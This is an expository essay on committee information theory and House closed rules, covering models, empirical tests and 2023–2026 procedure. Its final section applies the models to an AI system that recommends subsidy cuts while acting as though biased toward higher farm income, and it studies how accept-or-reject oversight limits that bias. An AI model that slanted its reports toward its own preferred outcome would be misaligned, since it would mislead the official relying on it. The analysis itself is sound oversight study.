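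Suppose the policy maker commits to accepting the mild policy every time and the aggressive policy half the time, at random. The adviser then expects a payoff of 1 from proposing either policy and has no reason to lie. If the adviser proposes the right one, the policy maker gets 1 in the mild state and an average of 1/2 in the aggressive state, which averages 3/4 overall. No other arrangement that leaves the adviser with no reason to lie does better. With a continuous range of policies, the policy maker does best by always accepting modest proposals and vetoing more ambitious ones with a probability that rises with how ambitious they are.

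A fixed rule is best, however, when the adviser likes the status quo exactly as much as one moderate policy. The policy maker can then agree to accept only that policy. Because the adviser is indifferent between the two outcomes, they lose nothing by proposing the policy only when it fits the facts.

The random veto is difficult to carry out. When the adviser proposes the aggressive policy, the policy maker knows that it is the right one and would gain by accepting it every time. But if the adviser expected this, it would propose the aggressive policy in both states. The policy maker therefore has to reject good proposals half the time, and visibly at random.

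The veto rate also has to match the adviser's preferences exactly. If the adviser values the aggressive policy at 2.1 instead of 2, it proposes that policy in both states, and the policy maker's average payoff falls to −0.5. If the adviser values it at 1.9, it always proposes the mild policy, and the payoff is −1. Both are worse than ignoring the adviser. An adviser who also cared a little about choosing the right policy would stay honest despite small errors in the veto rate, but its preferences would then depend on the facts.

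## When does the freedom to amend make a committee work harder?

In the models so far, advisers contribute knowledge of a fact. In the farm example, once the chamber knows how much farmers' other income will rise, it can use that number to write any subsidy policy it likes, including one the committee dislikes. A ban on amendments encourages study partly because it stops the chamber from using the committee's work this way.

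In *Policy-Specific Information and Informal Agenda Power* (2012), Alexander Hirsch and Kenneth Shotts consider work that has value only in the bill it was done for. They find that in that case the committee works harder under an open rule, and the chamber should never grant a closed one. A good deal of legislative work seems to be like this. In *Productive Policy Competition and Asymmetric Extremism* (2024), Hirsch quotes a presidential staffer who said that stating principles is very different from working out the technical details of a real proposal.

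### A bill with a position and a quality

Suppose the farm committee has to design a crop-insurance program. Members disagree about how generous it should be, but they would all rather have a program that is cheap to run and hard to defraud. A bill then has a position x, which is its generosity, and a quality v, which everyone values equally. Each side's payoff is:

v − (x − the position it wants)²

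The chamber wants x to be 0 and the committee wants x_c. These are payoffs, so larger is better.

The chamber first commits to an open or a closed rule. The committee then picks a position to work on and decides whether to spend effort k drafting a proper bill. If it does, the bill's quality is a random number above zero, which everyone sees. If it doesn't, the quality is zero. Finally, the chamber votes on the bill or, under an open rule, changes it. The committee has no private information in this model, so the only question is whether it will do the work.

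The result depends on what happens to the bill's quality, v, if someone changes its position. Hirsch and Shotts call quality transferable if it survives the change, and policy-specific if it drops to zero. Their examples come from the 2009 health care debate. Senators on the Finance Committee designed a more efficient way for Medicare, the public insurance program for the elderly, to pay for care, and the savings could have helped finance a liberal or a conservative reform. Another Senate committee worked out how to run a public insurance plan, which was no use for a reform without one.

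### A committee that wants 0.75

Hirsch and Shotts work through a case in which current law is at 0.5 and quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so low values are the most likely but high ones are possible. They consider committees that want 0, 0.75 or 1.5. Most of the figures below are calculated from their formulas.

If quality is transferable, the committee that wants 0.75 gains only the quality of its bill under an open rule, because the chamber can move the program to 0 and keep all of the quality. The committee therefore drafts if k is below 1. Under a closed rule, it can see how good its work is and then move the bill as far toward 0.75 as the chamber will accept. This extra influence raises the limit on k to 1.057. When k is between 1 and 1.057, only a closed rule gets the bill drafted, much as in the 1987 model.

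If quality is policy-specific, the chamber can no longer take the quality and leave the position. Under an open rule it can still go back to 0, but it would get a program with no quality. It therefore leaves the bill alone whenever v is at least x², which has probability e^(−x²). When the bill survives, its average quality is 1 + x², and the shift in position is worth 2x_c·x − x² to the committee. The committee's gain from drafting is therefore:

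e^(−x²) × (1 + 2x_c·x)

Under a closed rule the bill only has to beat current law, at position s, so it needs a quality of just x² − s². The committee's gain is:

e^(s² − x²) × (1 + 2x_c(x − s))

To maximize its gain, the committee picks x = 0.448 under the open rule and x = 0.629 under the closed rule.

| Kind of quality | Rule | Most the committee will pay to draft | Chamber's payoff if it drafts | Chamber's payoff if it doesn't |
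|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable | Open | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Transferable | Closed | 1.057 | 0.482 | −0.25 |
| Policy-specific | Open | 1.368 | 0.818 | 0 |
| Policy-specific | Closed | 1.032 | 0.615 | −0.25 |

At a cost of 1.04, the committee drafts only under a closed rule if quality is transferable, and only under an open rule if quality is policy-specific.

The committee works harder under the open rule because it has more to lose by doing nothing. If it drafts nothing, it gets the chamber's position, which is 0.75 from what it wants, whereas under the closed rule it would still get current law, which is only 0.25 away. Drafting is worth 1.368 to the committee under the open rule, with 0.982 from the quality and 0.386 from moving the policy. Under the closed rule the quality is worth almost the same, 0.990, but moving the policy is worth only 0.041. Hirsch and Shotts describe the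 closed rule and good drafting as substitutes, since a committee can use either to pull policy its way and needs less of one if it has the other.

If the committee would draft a bill under either rule, the chamber also does better under the open rule, because the committee must propose a more moderate bill for it to survive. This holds for transferable quality too. In the 1987 model, a chamber might give a closed rule to a committee that would have studied the issue anyway, because the bill then revealed more information. Here everyone can see the quality, so a closed rule has no such benefit.

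The reversal depends on where current law is. If s is 0, as most of the 1987 calculations assume, the two formulas are the same, and with policy-specific quality the choice of rule makes no difference. So the closed rule discourages drafting only when it also protects a law that the chamber would like to change. That law doesn't have to lean toward the committee. If it were at −0.5, the committee could propose 0.5 without doing any work, and the chamber would have no reason to prefer the existing law.

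### Biased committees draft more

A biased committee is more willing to draft because it cares more about moving the policy. With policy-specific quality and an open rule, the most effort a committee will put into drafting is 1 if it agrees with the chamber, 1.368 if its preferred policy is 0.75, and 1.959 if its preferred policy is 1.5. In Hirsch and Shotts's model, the chamber therefore appoints the most moderate committee that will still do the work. That is the committee at 0.75 if drafting takes 1.2 units of effort, and the one at 1.5 if it takes 1.5 units. Even with the more extreme committee, the chamber's average payoff is 0.731, compared with zero if there is no drafting.

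In the 1987 model, by contrast, a more biased committee was less willing to study under an open rule. The chamber also has more reason to worry about bias when quality is transferable, because it can then get a bill that takes effort to draft only by granting a closed rule. Under that rule, the committee that wants 1.5 would draft the bill even if the effort lowered its payoff by up to 1.657, but it would use almost all of the quality to move policy toward what it wants. The chamber's payoff would be −0.115, so the chamber would rather have no bill. In this example, it would grant a closed rule only to committees that want less than about 1.28.

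### How much quality has to be lost?

Most drafting probably keeps its quality under some amendments and loses it under others. Hirsch and Shotts show that their result holds if quality falls quickly enough as the chamber moves the bill from its original position. The analysis doesn't change at all if quality falls faster than the chamber's policy loss grows at the committee's favorite position. For the committee at 0.75, quality must fall by more than 1.5 units for each unit of movement.

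In this example the open rule needs much less than that. Suppose quality falls by 0.08 for each unit of movement, so that moving the program from 0.75 to 0 would destroy 0.06, or 6% of the average quality. The committee can then draft a bill at 0.04 and be sure that the chamber won't move it, because the chamber would lose more in quality than it gained in position. Drafting this bill is worth 1.058 to the committee, while a closed rule is worth at most 1.057, its value when quality is fully transferable. The closed rule's advantage, which was small even at full transferability, therefore disappears once a small part of the quality is tied to the bill.

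Sometimes only the committee can keep a bill's quality while changing its policy position. Its staff may know how to write laws that survive court challenges and that agencies can carry out, whatever position those laws take, while the chamber's members don't. Hirsch and Shotts find that the chamber should again always choose an open rule in this case. In the numerical example, the committee would be willing to put up to 1.52 units of effort into drafting under the open rule and up to 1.06 under the closed rule.

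### Which bills are like this?

Choosing a tax rate is close to the situation in the 1987 model. Legislators need a forecast of how much revenue each rate would raise, and the same forecast helps those who want a high rate and those who want a low one. Hirsch and Shotts put the Cold War defense budget in the same category, because estimates of Soviet strength would have helped both hawks and doves decide how much to spend. They also include the size of the 2009 economic stimulus, because everyone would have wanted a larger package for a worse recession.

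A detailed regulatory scheme is closer to their own model. Its definitions, exemptions, deadlines and penalties have to work together, and a member who wants a different kind of regulation can't reuse many of them. Hirsch and Shotts give the example of a missile shield, which even doves would want to work if the government was going to build one. In *Competitive Policy Entrepreneurship* (2013), an earlier version of their later work, they point out that knowing how to design a good school voucher program doesn't help anyone improve public schools. Hirsch uses a 2008 model by Steven Callander to relate the difference to complexity. On a simple issue, someone who knows what one policy would do can work out what the others would do, but on a very complex issue they can infer almost nothing about the others.

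Real bills are usually a mixture. A tax bill contains both rates and long rules about what counts as income, and a crop-insurance bill depends on forecasts of harvests. Hirsch and Shotts predict that committees will get restrictive rules more often when their expertise is transferable, but they don't test this. A test would have to measure transferability separately from the rule, which looks difficult. Their model also leaves out the committee's temptation to misreport, so it doesn't rebut the 1987 argument for a closed rule on a bill that depends mainly on a private forecast.

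### Competing drafters

Under an open rule, people outside the committee can also draft bills. *Competitive Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2015) models two drafters on opposite sides of a decision-maker. Each drafter picks a position and chooses how much effort to spend on quality, and it can't recover that effort if its bill loses. The decision-maker chooses whichever bill it prefers, or its own favorite position with no quality.

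Suppose the chamber wants a policy at 0 and two drafters want policies at −0.75 and 0.75. Producing a unit of quality takes effort that lowers a drafter's payoff by 2, but the quality raises each player's payoff by only 1, so nobody would produce it for its own sake. A single drafter would write a bill at 0.375 with a quality of 0.141, just enough for the chamber to accept it. The drafter gets all of the benefit, and the chamber's payoff is zero.

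With two drafters, neither can settle on one bill, because the other could beat it by adding slightly more quality. In equilibrium they choose at random from a range of bills, and the more extreme bills have enough extra quality that the chamber prefers them. By the paper's formulas, the winning bill has an average quality of 0.267 and the chamber's average payoff is 0.196. The drafters are worse off than if neither could draft (−0.716 each, compared with −0.563), but neither can safely stop while the other continues.

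The chamber's payoff rises with the square of the drafters' bias, so it would be about 0.785 if they wanted −1.5 and 1.5. In the models of rival experts, a second expert had little reason to learn what the first already knew. Here, each drafter has a reason to work harder to avoid living under a rival's bill, although the losing drafter's effort is wasted.

A rival drafter doesn't help, however, if it wants exactly what the chamber wants. It never drafts, because it has no wish to move policy and improving quality alone isn't worth the effort, so the other drafter behaves as if it were alone. Rivals who differ in their bias can still be useful. Hirsch finds that as one side becomes more extreme, the more moderate side drafts less often, but the chamber does better. The extreme drafter has to keep up its effort because the moderate one would otherwise start drafting again. It is therefore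 hard to judge how well a chamber is doing from the number of competing bills.

### When nobody else can draft

Hirsch and Shotts's *Policy-Development Monopolies* (2018) studies a single skilled drafter, such as a government agency or a rich interest group, and three ways for a decision-maker to get more out of it. The decision-maker can build its own drafting staff, encourage rivals with different preferences, or hand the decision to someone whose preferences lean against the drafter's. To be a credible threat, the staff presumably must be able to draft with little effort, because a neutral drafter who finds drafting difficult does nothing in the 2015 model.

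To illustrate the third remedy, suppose the lone drafter wants 0.75 and the chamber lets an official who wants −0.25 make the decision. If the drafter does nothing, the official will choose −0.25, which the drafter dislikes more than 0. To get a bill accepted, the drafter now has to offer a position of 0.25 with a quality of 0.25. The chamber's payoff is then 0.1875 instead of 0, nearly as good as with two competing drafters. However, the chamber has to leave the decision to an official whose views it doesn't share.

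*Ken Shotts* (MacBride, 2014), an article for Stanford's business school, describes how the two researchers apply this to finance. They argue that a regulator skeptical of the industry gets better proposals from it than a sympathetic one does. In their model, the public has no reason to want an agency that sides with the industry. They also suggest that term limits make state legislatures depend more on outside drafters, such as lobbyists and the governor's staff, because members are less able to draft for themselves.

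A veto can have a similar effect. In *Veto Players and Policy Development*, Hirsch and Shotts (2025) extend the model of competing drafters by adding players who can block a bill, with current law off center. The side that likes current law drafts less, or stops drafting, because the veto protects that law. The other side has to write a bill good enough that an opponent with a veto will accept it, and the extra quality also benefits the center. The center can be better off with veto players than without them if those players are somewhat extreme, but if they are very extreme, neither side drafts anything and current law stays.

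Hirsch and Shotts apply this to the filibuster, which means most bills in the United States Senate need 60 of 100 votes. They cite the columnist Ruth Marcus, who argued in 2010 that the Senate's health care bill was better than the House's because it had to win 60 votes. In their account, both parties drafted bills in the 1970s, then the majority drafted while the minority obstructed, and finally the Senate reached gridlock. They show that the senators whose votes decide whether a filibuster succeeds have moved apart faster than the middle members of the two parties, as their explanation requires. This is evidence about senators' preferences, but the model's claims about the quality of bills are much harder to check.

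## Can a legislature keep a promise not to amend, and does the House use closed rules to reward expertise?

Suppose the chamber has promised the farm committee a closed rule. The committee then reports a bill to cut subsidies by $750 million, which reveals that farmers' other income will rise by $800 million. Now that the chamber has this information, it would do better to break its promise and cut subsidies by $800 million.

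The 1987 model assumes that the legislature keeps its promise not to amend, although the House votes on a special rule only after it has seen the bill. Gilligan and Krehbiel acknowledge the mismatch and call the assumption rigid.

### If the promise doesn't bind

A chamber that picks the rule after seeing the bill can't gain from a closed rule, because an open rule lets it either pass the same bill or amend it. The committee knows this before it holds any hearings, so it behaves as if it faced an open rule. If its bias is $50 million, it reports only which of three intervals contains the truth, and it studies only if the cost is below 0.0674, instead of the 0.0852 that would apply if the chamber could commit to a closed rule.

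A chamber that cannot keep a promise not to amend might still grant closed rules. Under an open rule, the committee could propose exactly the cuts the chamber would choose. The chamber would then lose nothing by forbidding amendments, because it had none to make, and it would save time. A House could therefore pass every bill under a closed rule without rewarding anyone for study, so a large number of closed rules is weak evidence that the House keeps promises to its committees.

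A chamber that expects to deal with the same committee again has a reason to keep its word. Suppose the committee never trusts the chamber again after one broken promise. The chamber is most tempted to break its promise when the committee with a bias of $50 million proposes a cut of $300 million. The chamber infers that other income will rise by about $400 million, and changing the cut to $400 million would reduce its expected loss by 0.01. If the committee would study under either rule, each later farm bill under a closed rule is worth 0.0128 to the chamber. The chamber therefore does better to keep its promise if there is always at least a 44% chance of another equally important farm bill.

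The same arithmetic for other cases gives the lowest chance of a further bill at which the promise holds:

| Committee's bias | Committee studies under either rule | Committee studies only under a closed rule |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 44% | 11% |
| $150 million | 97% | 68% |

A chamber can easily keep a promise not to amend when the committee is moderate and the subject is difficult. The promise is very hard to keep when the committee is more biased and would study the subject anyway, because the chamber gives up more on each bill and gets less in return. In the 1987 model, a closed rule is the chamber's better choice in all four cases, so the model overstates how many closed rules a chamber could credibly offer.

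These figures assume that the chamber is a single decision-maker with a long memory. But House members face election every two years, and many of them may be gone before they can benefit from the committee's next study.

Gilligan and Krehbiel answer that the House gives much of its procedural power to people who take a longer view. Precedents and standing rules are hard to change for the sake of one bill. Party leaders and members of the Rules Committee, who make the promises in practice, tend to have served for a long time and expect to stay, so they have reputations to protect. Gilligan and Krehbiel also describe these leaders and members as ideologically moderate, and so more inclined to serve the whole chamber than one faction. They say the result is close to a binding promise, but that the point needs more work.

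The argument about reputation seems sound, but it requires leaders to care about the chamber's middle member. A leader known for being reliable to their own party could use the same powers quite differently.

### A promise written into law

Trade agreements follow the order the model requires. Since 1974, Congress has at times set the procedure by law before the president's negotiators finish their work. Under this procedure, called fast-track authority and later trade promotion authority, each house must vote yes or no on the agreement by a deadline, without amendments. The negotiators are in the committee's position, and they know in advance that Congress won't rewrite what they bring back.

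Fast track also prevents amendments that could undo a trade agreement. The agreement needs a foreign government's consent, so a member who changes one clause may lose all of it. That government also has little reason to make its final offer if Congress can change the terms afterwards.

Even so, the promise isn't binding. The Constitution lets each house set its own rules, and the 1974 law treats the fast-track procedures as part of those rules, which either house may change at any time. In April 2008 President George W. Bush submitted an agreement with Colombia over the objections of House Democratic leaders. Within days, the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the agreement's timetable.

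The House stopped promising to vote, but it kept the ban on amendments and never rewrote the text. Congress approved the agreement in October 2011, after Colombia had accepted a plan to better protect workers and trade unionists. The delay thus had some of the effect of an amendment, since opponents could hold out for concessions outside the text.

A more recent case concerns the president's emergency tariffs. A 1977 law lets the president impose measures in a national emergency, and the National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives Congress a fast procedure for voting to end the emergency. In September 2025 the House adopted a special rule that blocked this procedure for President Trump's tariffs. According to Roll Call's *House Rules Committee moves to protect Trump's tariffs from congressional disapproval* (2026), the vote was 213 to 211, after three Republicans switched sides in return for a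 pledge that the block would end on January 31, 2026. The House changed the end date the next day, as promised. In February 2026 the Rules Committee voted 8 to 3 to bring the block back until July 31, as part of a rule for debating three unrelated bills.

In both cases, a statute had guaranteed members a vote, and a simple majority was enough to remove the guarantee. The three Republicans got their end date, but the leadership still asked for another block days later, despite the pledge. A committee that relied on a promise about next year's special rule would have even less protection, because no statute would back that promise.

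Fast track still gives negotiators more security than an ordinary committee has. Someone has to propose breaking the promise, a majority has to vote for it in public, and the foreign government can see who did so. The Colombia vote was also unusual enough to cause its own dispute. The law seems to make breaking a promise politically harder, but not impossible.

### The tax committee's long run

The House had no comparable law for tax bills, but by custom the Committee on Ways and Means, which writes them, received closed rules on them for 42 years, until the mid-1970s. Gilligan and Krehbiel read this as a reward for specialization. In accounts of the period, the usual justification was the complexity of tax law. If complexity means uncertainty about what a law will do, this is the same as Gilligan and Krehbiel's explanation.

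The long run of closed rules on tax bills is some of the best evidence that a committee could count on a promise. In 1960, a member of Ways and Means could be fairly sure that the House wouldn't rewrite the committee's next tax bill, even before the vote on a rule. It is harder to say whether the House was responding to the committee's work. If the House had weighed the committee's bias and the difficulty of the subject each time, it would probably have granted an open rule at some point in four decades of depression, war and changing majorities. The unbroken run looks more like a custom, which would make the promise reliable but also makes it hard to tell why the House kept it.

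The end of the run of closed rules is more informative. By Gilligan and Krehbiel's account, the committee had become larger, more liberal and more junior, and its chairman somewhat unpredictable. The committee had stopped doing good work, so the House stopped rewarding it with closed rules. In the model, a more liberal committee's preferences might be further from the chamber's, and a more junior committee would find it harder to develop expertise.

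But the House changed at the same time. The survey of the 118th Congress by the House Committee on Rules (2025) describes a large influx of new Democrats in the mid-1970s, many of them independent-minded, and a reform movement that spread power among subcommittees. If the chamber had also become more liberal, the committee may have been no further from it than before. New members who distrusted senior chairmen would also have wanted to end the committee's privileges, whatever the quality of its bills. The case fits the informational theory, but Gilligan and Krehbiel present it after the fact, in a footnote, and don't measure the committee's work before and after.

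### The energy bill of 1977

National energy legislation was in wide demand in the 1970s, but several sessions of Congress ended without any. Gilligan and Krehbiel point out that the House's solution used all three levers in their model.

The House created a temporary committee, the Ad Hoc Committee on Energy, and gave it special staff, some newly hired and some borrowed from other committees, which made the subject easier to study. Its members included subcommittee chairmen who already knew the subject because their committees shared responsibility for energy and had previously fought over it. The new committee was also more moderate on energy than many of those committees, which reduced the bias. The bill came to the floor under a modified rule that allowed only amendments offered by the Ad Hoc Committee, and the House passed the bill.

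Because the House made all three changes at once, the case can't show how much the restrictive rule contributed. The formulas suggest it may have been the least important. With a committee bias of $10 million, the chamber's expected loss is 0.0033 under an open rule, versus 0.0833 if the chamber knows nothing. A closed rule reduces the loss further, to 0.0001, but this gain is small compared with what the chamber already gains from a moderate, well-staffed committee.

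If the committee's members had fought over energy policy before, they probably leaned in different directions, and the case for restricting amendments to a divided committee's bill is weaker. An open rule, however, would have let every losing faction reopen the compromise on the floor. Preventing that is a good reason for a restrictive rule, but the purpose would be to protect a bargain rather than to reward study.

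### A test on ten years of votes

Cases chosen because they fit a theory are weak evidence for it. A better test is to compare many bills and see which ones the House protected from amendments. In the 1990s Krehbiel and two critics, Douglas Dion and John Huber, argued over what such comparisons show, including whether restrictive rules go to committees near the middle of the House, as the informational theory predicts, or help bills that stray from the middle.

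In *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation*, Ambrus, Sándor and You (2012) used votes from January 2001 to January 2011 to test the lobbyist model described earlier, in which the chamber should grant a closed rule if the lobbyist's bias is moderate and an open rule if it is large. They couldn't observe which lobbyists stood behind each bill, so they used the bill's sponsor, the member who introduced it, as a stand-in, assuming that sponsors and their allied interest groups want the same thing.

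They measured preferences with a standard score based on members' roll-call votes, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). A sponsor's bias is the distance between the sponsor's score and that of the House majority leader, who stands in for the chamber. They counted both structured and fully closed rules as closed. They counted a rule as open if it only required members to print amendments in advance or limited the time for amendments. This left 541 votes on final passage.

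Closed rules were less common for bills from more biased sponsors. As a sponsor's distance from the majority leader rose from 0 to 0.45, the estimated chance of a closed rule fell from over 90% to 60%. In a simple regression, each additional 0.1 of distance lowered the chance by about 5 percentage points (coefficient −0.539, standard error 0.190). The effect came mainly from fully open rules becoming more common and fully closed rules less common as distance increased.

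The result is fragile, however. When Ambrus and colleagues compared bills only within the same committee and Congress, the coefficient shrank to −0.139 and lost statistical significance. They argue that the simple regression is the right test because few committees receive many rules of both types in the same Congress, so there is little to compare. But the simple regression can also pick up other differences between committees. For example, annual spending bills by custom mostly came to the floor under open rules in those years, and in the Republican Congresses the chairman of the Appropriations Committee was about 0.25 to 0.3 away from the majority leader. Such a custom would produce part of the pattern even if sponsors' biases did not affect the choice of rule.

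The result is also weaker with two other measures. When Ambrus and colleagues used the Speaker's score in place of the majority leader's, the relationship was still negative but no longer significant. When they used ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that scores members on selected votes, the relationship was close to zero. Ambrus and colleagues suggest that these two measures are noisier.

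A more basic problem is that the regression measures bias as distance from the majority leader, while the informational theory is about the middle member of the whole House. In 2001, Republicans held 222 seats, so the middle member was one of the most moderate Republicans, while the majority leader, Dick Armey, scored 0.636. A moderate Republican who scored 0.1 would count as heavily biased by this measure, despite being close to the middle of the House. The regression therefore shows that bills from members close to the majority leader tended to get more protection. We would also expect this if leaders used closed rules to help their own side, so the finding can't distinguish between the two theories.

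Ambrus and colleagues found stronger support for a different prediction, that committees should lean the same way as the people who bring them information. They looked at 175 bills that the Speaker could have sent to any of several committees, slightly more than three on average. For 128 of them (73%), the main responsibility went to the committee whose chairman was closest to the sponsor. For the rest, the chosen committee was only slightly further away. Across these bills, a committee's bias rose by about 0.6 for each unit increase in the sponsor's bias.

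This fits the idea that a sympathetic committee gets better information, but there are simpler explanations. Chairmen often introduce the major bills their own committees handle, which makes the match automatic. Members who care about a subject also tend to join the committee that deals with it and to share the views of its interest groups. Ambrus and colleagues cite earlier work by Ken Kollman, who found the same match between lobbyists and committees and gave this second explanation.

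They also compare closed rules with other procedures that bar amendments. The sponsors of 152 bills under fully closed rules were an average of 0.157 from the majority leader. The average was 0.22 for sponsors in 52 votes on bills that came up by unanimous consent or under suspension of the rules, which needs a two-thirds majority. The difference was only marginally significant. A plausible explanation is that a sponsor's views matter less when a bill has support from both parties.

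Ambrus and colleagues don't claim that information explains everything. They note the large variation in their data and cite a review by Tim Groseclose and David King, which compared four theories of congressional committees with a list of well-known facts and concluded that none fitted them all.

### Leaders, parties and the Rules Committee

On the partisan account, majority party leaders restrict amendments to protect their party. An amendment can let a few majority members join the minority to change a bill that most of the majority likes. It can also force members in close districts to cast a vote that an opponent will use against them. A closed rule prevents both, so it rewards the party's program and its vulnerable members, whether or not a committee has studied the subject.

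The Rules Committee's history gives some idea of when this account applies. The Speaker chaired the committee until 1910, when a revolt by progressive Republicans and Democrats removed him from it. From 1937 to 1961 a coalition of Southern Democrats and Republicans dominated the committee and sometimes refused to grant rules for bills that the majority leadership wanted. In 1975 the Democrats let the Speaker choose their members of the committee, subject to caucus approval, and in 1989 the Republicans gave their leader the same power. The committee now describes itself mainly as the scheduling arm of the majority leadership.

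The Speaker therefore did not control the Rules Committee for most of Ways and Means' 42-year run. This counts against a purely partisan explanation of closed rules on tax bills in that period, and makes the informational and distributive explanations more plausible.

The general growth in restrictions is evidence against the informational theory, because it came after the change of 1975. Ambrus and colleagues quote figures from Stanley Bach and Steven Smith's *Managing Uncertainty in the House of Representatives*, which show that the share of special rules limiting amendments in some way rose from 15.7% in 1975–76 to 28.8% in 1981–82 and 44.6% in 1985–86. Bills are unlikely to have become three times as uncertain in ten years. However, party control of the Rules Committee had changed, and members had become more willing to challenge committees on the floor. That greater willingness leaves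 some room for the informational theory, since a committee that expects more amendments has more need of protection.

Votes on the rules offer another test. In the 1987 model, better information benefits every member equally, whatever policy they prefer. Members disagree about a closed rule only because it moves policy toward what the committee wants. For a committee with a bias of $50 million that would study anyway, the formulas imply that members should oppose the closed rule only if they want farm income to fall by more than about $128 million. If the committee would study only under a closed rule, the threshold is about $800 million, nearly the whole range of uncertainty.

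If closed rules mainly produced information, many minority-party members should vote for them, especially on difficult subjects. But the parties usually divide almost completely on these votes. The informational theory can explain this only if nearly every minority member holds opposing views far from the committee's, or if members doubt that the committee learned anything. The partisan theory predicts the division without either assumption. Members might also vote against a rule to oppose the other party's agenda, so the votes don't measure what they think of the information.

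### Closed rules up to 2026

The House now restricts amendments to nearly every measure it considers under a special rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Offering an Amendment on the House Floor Under a Structured Rule* explains that members can usually offer an amendment only if a special rule lists it.

The latest complete figures are for the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024 with a narrow Republican majority. They come from a dissent by the Rules Committee's Democratic members at the end of the committee's survey. By their count there were 115 closed rules, or 57% of the total. The previous record was 103, in the Republican Congress of 2017–18. The committee rejected nearly 6,000 of the amendments members submitted. It rejected 84% of those from Democrats, 57% of those from Republicans and 67% of the bipartisan ones.

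The Republican majority described the same two years as a return to openness. It reported over 40% more rules allowing amendments than in either of the previous two Congresses, more amendments on the floor than in the previous four years combined, and the first modified-open rule (open apart from a printing requirement or a time limit) in more than three Congresses. Both accounts could be right, because a few large bills can account for many amendments while most bills allow none. Members offered nearly 1,600 amendments to a single bill.

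The partisan theory predicts the gap between 84% and 57%, because leaders have more reason to block the other party's amendments. The 57% is more surprising, because it suggests that leaders also restrict their own members, either to save time or to stop factions within the majority from changing a bill. The informational theory could explain restrictions on both parties as a way to protect the committee's work, but it would not explain why the minority's amendments fared so much worse.

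The dissent also accuses the majority of skipping committee hearings and drafting sessions on dozens of occasions. This is an opponent's description, but if it is even roughly right, it damages the informational theory, because a closed rule can reward a committee's study only if the committee has done some. If current law is unpopular and nobody has studied the alternative, the 1987 model implies that the chamber is worse off under a closed rule than an open one.

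The 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, has continued in the same way. Congress.wiki's *House Special Rules* (2026), an unofficial count, lists 61 rules covering 160 measures. Of the 34 rules it has classified, 31 tightly limited amendments. Five rules from the spring and summer of 2026, as the legislative trackers Legilist (2026) and Bill Sponsor (2026) record them, give a more detailed picture:

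| Date of the rule | Measures under a closed rule | Measures under a structured rule | Measures under an open rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 15 | At least 3 | 0 | 0 |
| April 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| May 12 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| June 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| June 30 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

These five rules aren't a random sample, but at least 16 of the 20 or more measures were closed and none was open. The rules also bundle several measures into one resolution, so members have a single vote and can't support a closed rule for one committee while opposing it for another. This makes it hard for the House to use closed rules to reward particular committees for particular work.

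With so little variation, we can learn less and less about committees from the choice between open and closed rules. The 1987 model predicts a mixture, with closed rules for moderate committees and open rules for very biased ones, as well as for some extreme ones on easy subjects. Krishna and Morgan's result would allow closed rules for all one-sided committees, however biased. A House that uses almost only closed rules therefore doesn't contradict every informational model, but it does contradict the idea that the House withholds closed rules from committees that don't deserve them. In their 2012 paper, Ambrus and colleagues rejected a version of their model in which the chamber could also choose the sponsor, because it predicted only closed rules, and open rules were then common. The House of 2026 looks closer to the rejected version, though probably for reasons unrelated to that model.

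The distributive theory also predicts restrictions on most bills, since every committee wants its part of the bargain protected. It explains the party divide less well. If members who want farm subsidies trade votes with members who want dams, support should cross party lines, but support for the 118th Congress's closed rules mostly did not. The trading partners could all belong to the majority party, but then the theory is hard to distinguish from the partisan one.

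### Rules that fail

The partisan theory also has a problem, because the majority party no longer reliably supports its leaders' rules. The House defeated seven rules in the 118th Congress, the most since the early 1970s. According to the Democratic dissent, the last defeat before that Congress was more than twenty years earlier. A Republican member of the Rules Committee once voted against a rule he was managing on the floor.

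Roll Call's *These House votes were once routine. Now they're nail-biters* (2026) reports that the House rejected two more rules in 2025 and that at least one Republican defected on 18 rules that year. In January 2026 a rule passed by 214 to 213 after leaders spent about half an hour persuading holdouts. One Republican said he agreed only after the Speaker promised him a meeting with a cabinet member about ethanol. On June 30 the House defeated the rule in the last row of the table by 198 to 224. Roll Call's *Rule for debate on mining, whales, socialism measures squeaks by* (2026) describes a rule that survived on September 1 only because two Democrats made up for five Republican defections.

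These votes show that a majority can refuse a closed rule, as the informational theory requires. If members accepted restrictions automatically, the rules would not be evidence of what they want. But the defeats don't seem to be judgments of committee expertise. Molly Reynolds of the Brookings Institution told Roll Call that members sometimes hold up a rule because of something in the bill, and sometimes because they are upset about another matter and see an opportunity. The ethanol meeting is an example of the second.

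Frequent defeats also make promises about future rules less reliable. Gilligan and Krehbiel's defense depended on leaders who could keep their promises. A Speaker who needs nearly every vote in the majority can't guarantee a farm committee that its bill will get a closed rule next year. He may be able to offer one only by trading something else for it, and then whether the rule passes depends on the last few holdouts rather than on whether the committee did its work.

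## If people may only accept or reject an AI system's recommendation, does it have more reason to report honestly?

In the AI version of this example, a government official takes the place of the House and an AI system takes the place of the farm committee. The system forecasts how much farmers' other income will rise and recommends a subsidy cut, and the official sets the subsidies. If she may only accept or reject the recommendation, she chooses between the recommended cut and current law, which cuts subsidies by $500 million. If she may amend it freely, she can choose any figure.

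The committee argument depends on the committee's preferences, so applying it to an AI system requires something equivalent to preferences. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, offer one reading of an AI system's preferences, as shorthand for coherent behavior. On this reading, a system wants higher farm income only in the sense that its choices consistently favor it. Training on people's ratings or a company's interest in sales could produce such a bias.

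### A small bias in a known direction

If the system acts as though it wants farm income to rise by $50 million, and the official knows this, the 1987 results apply unchanged. Limiting her to accepting or rejecting its recommendation lowers her expected loss from 0.0159 to 0.0032, but farm income usually ends up $50 million higher than she wants. The limit gives the system more reason to reveal its forecast, but no more reason to recommend what she would choose.

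A committee's leanings are fairly public because its members have voting records, but an official may have only a rough idea of an AI system's bias. Accept-or-reject use can still work despite this uncertainty, at least for some proposals. Suppose the system recommends a cut of $750 million. If the official accepts, farm income ends up too high by the amount of the system's bias. If she refuses, it ends up too high by the bias plus $250 million. So she should accept regardless of the size of the bias, as long as she is sure the system is biased toward generosity.

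If she doesn't know the direction, this reasoning fails. A system whose goal was for farm income to fall by $200 million would also recommend a $750 million cut if it had found a rise of $550 million. Accepting would then leave farmers $200 million worse off, while current law would leave them only $50 million better off.

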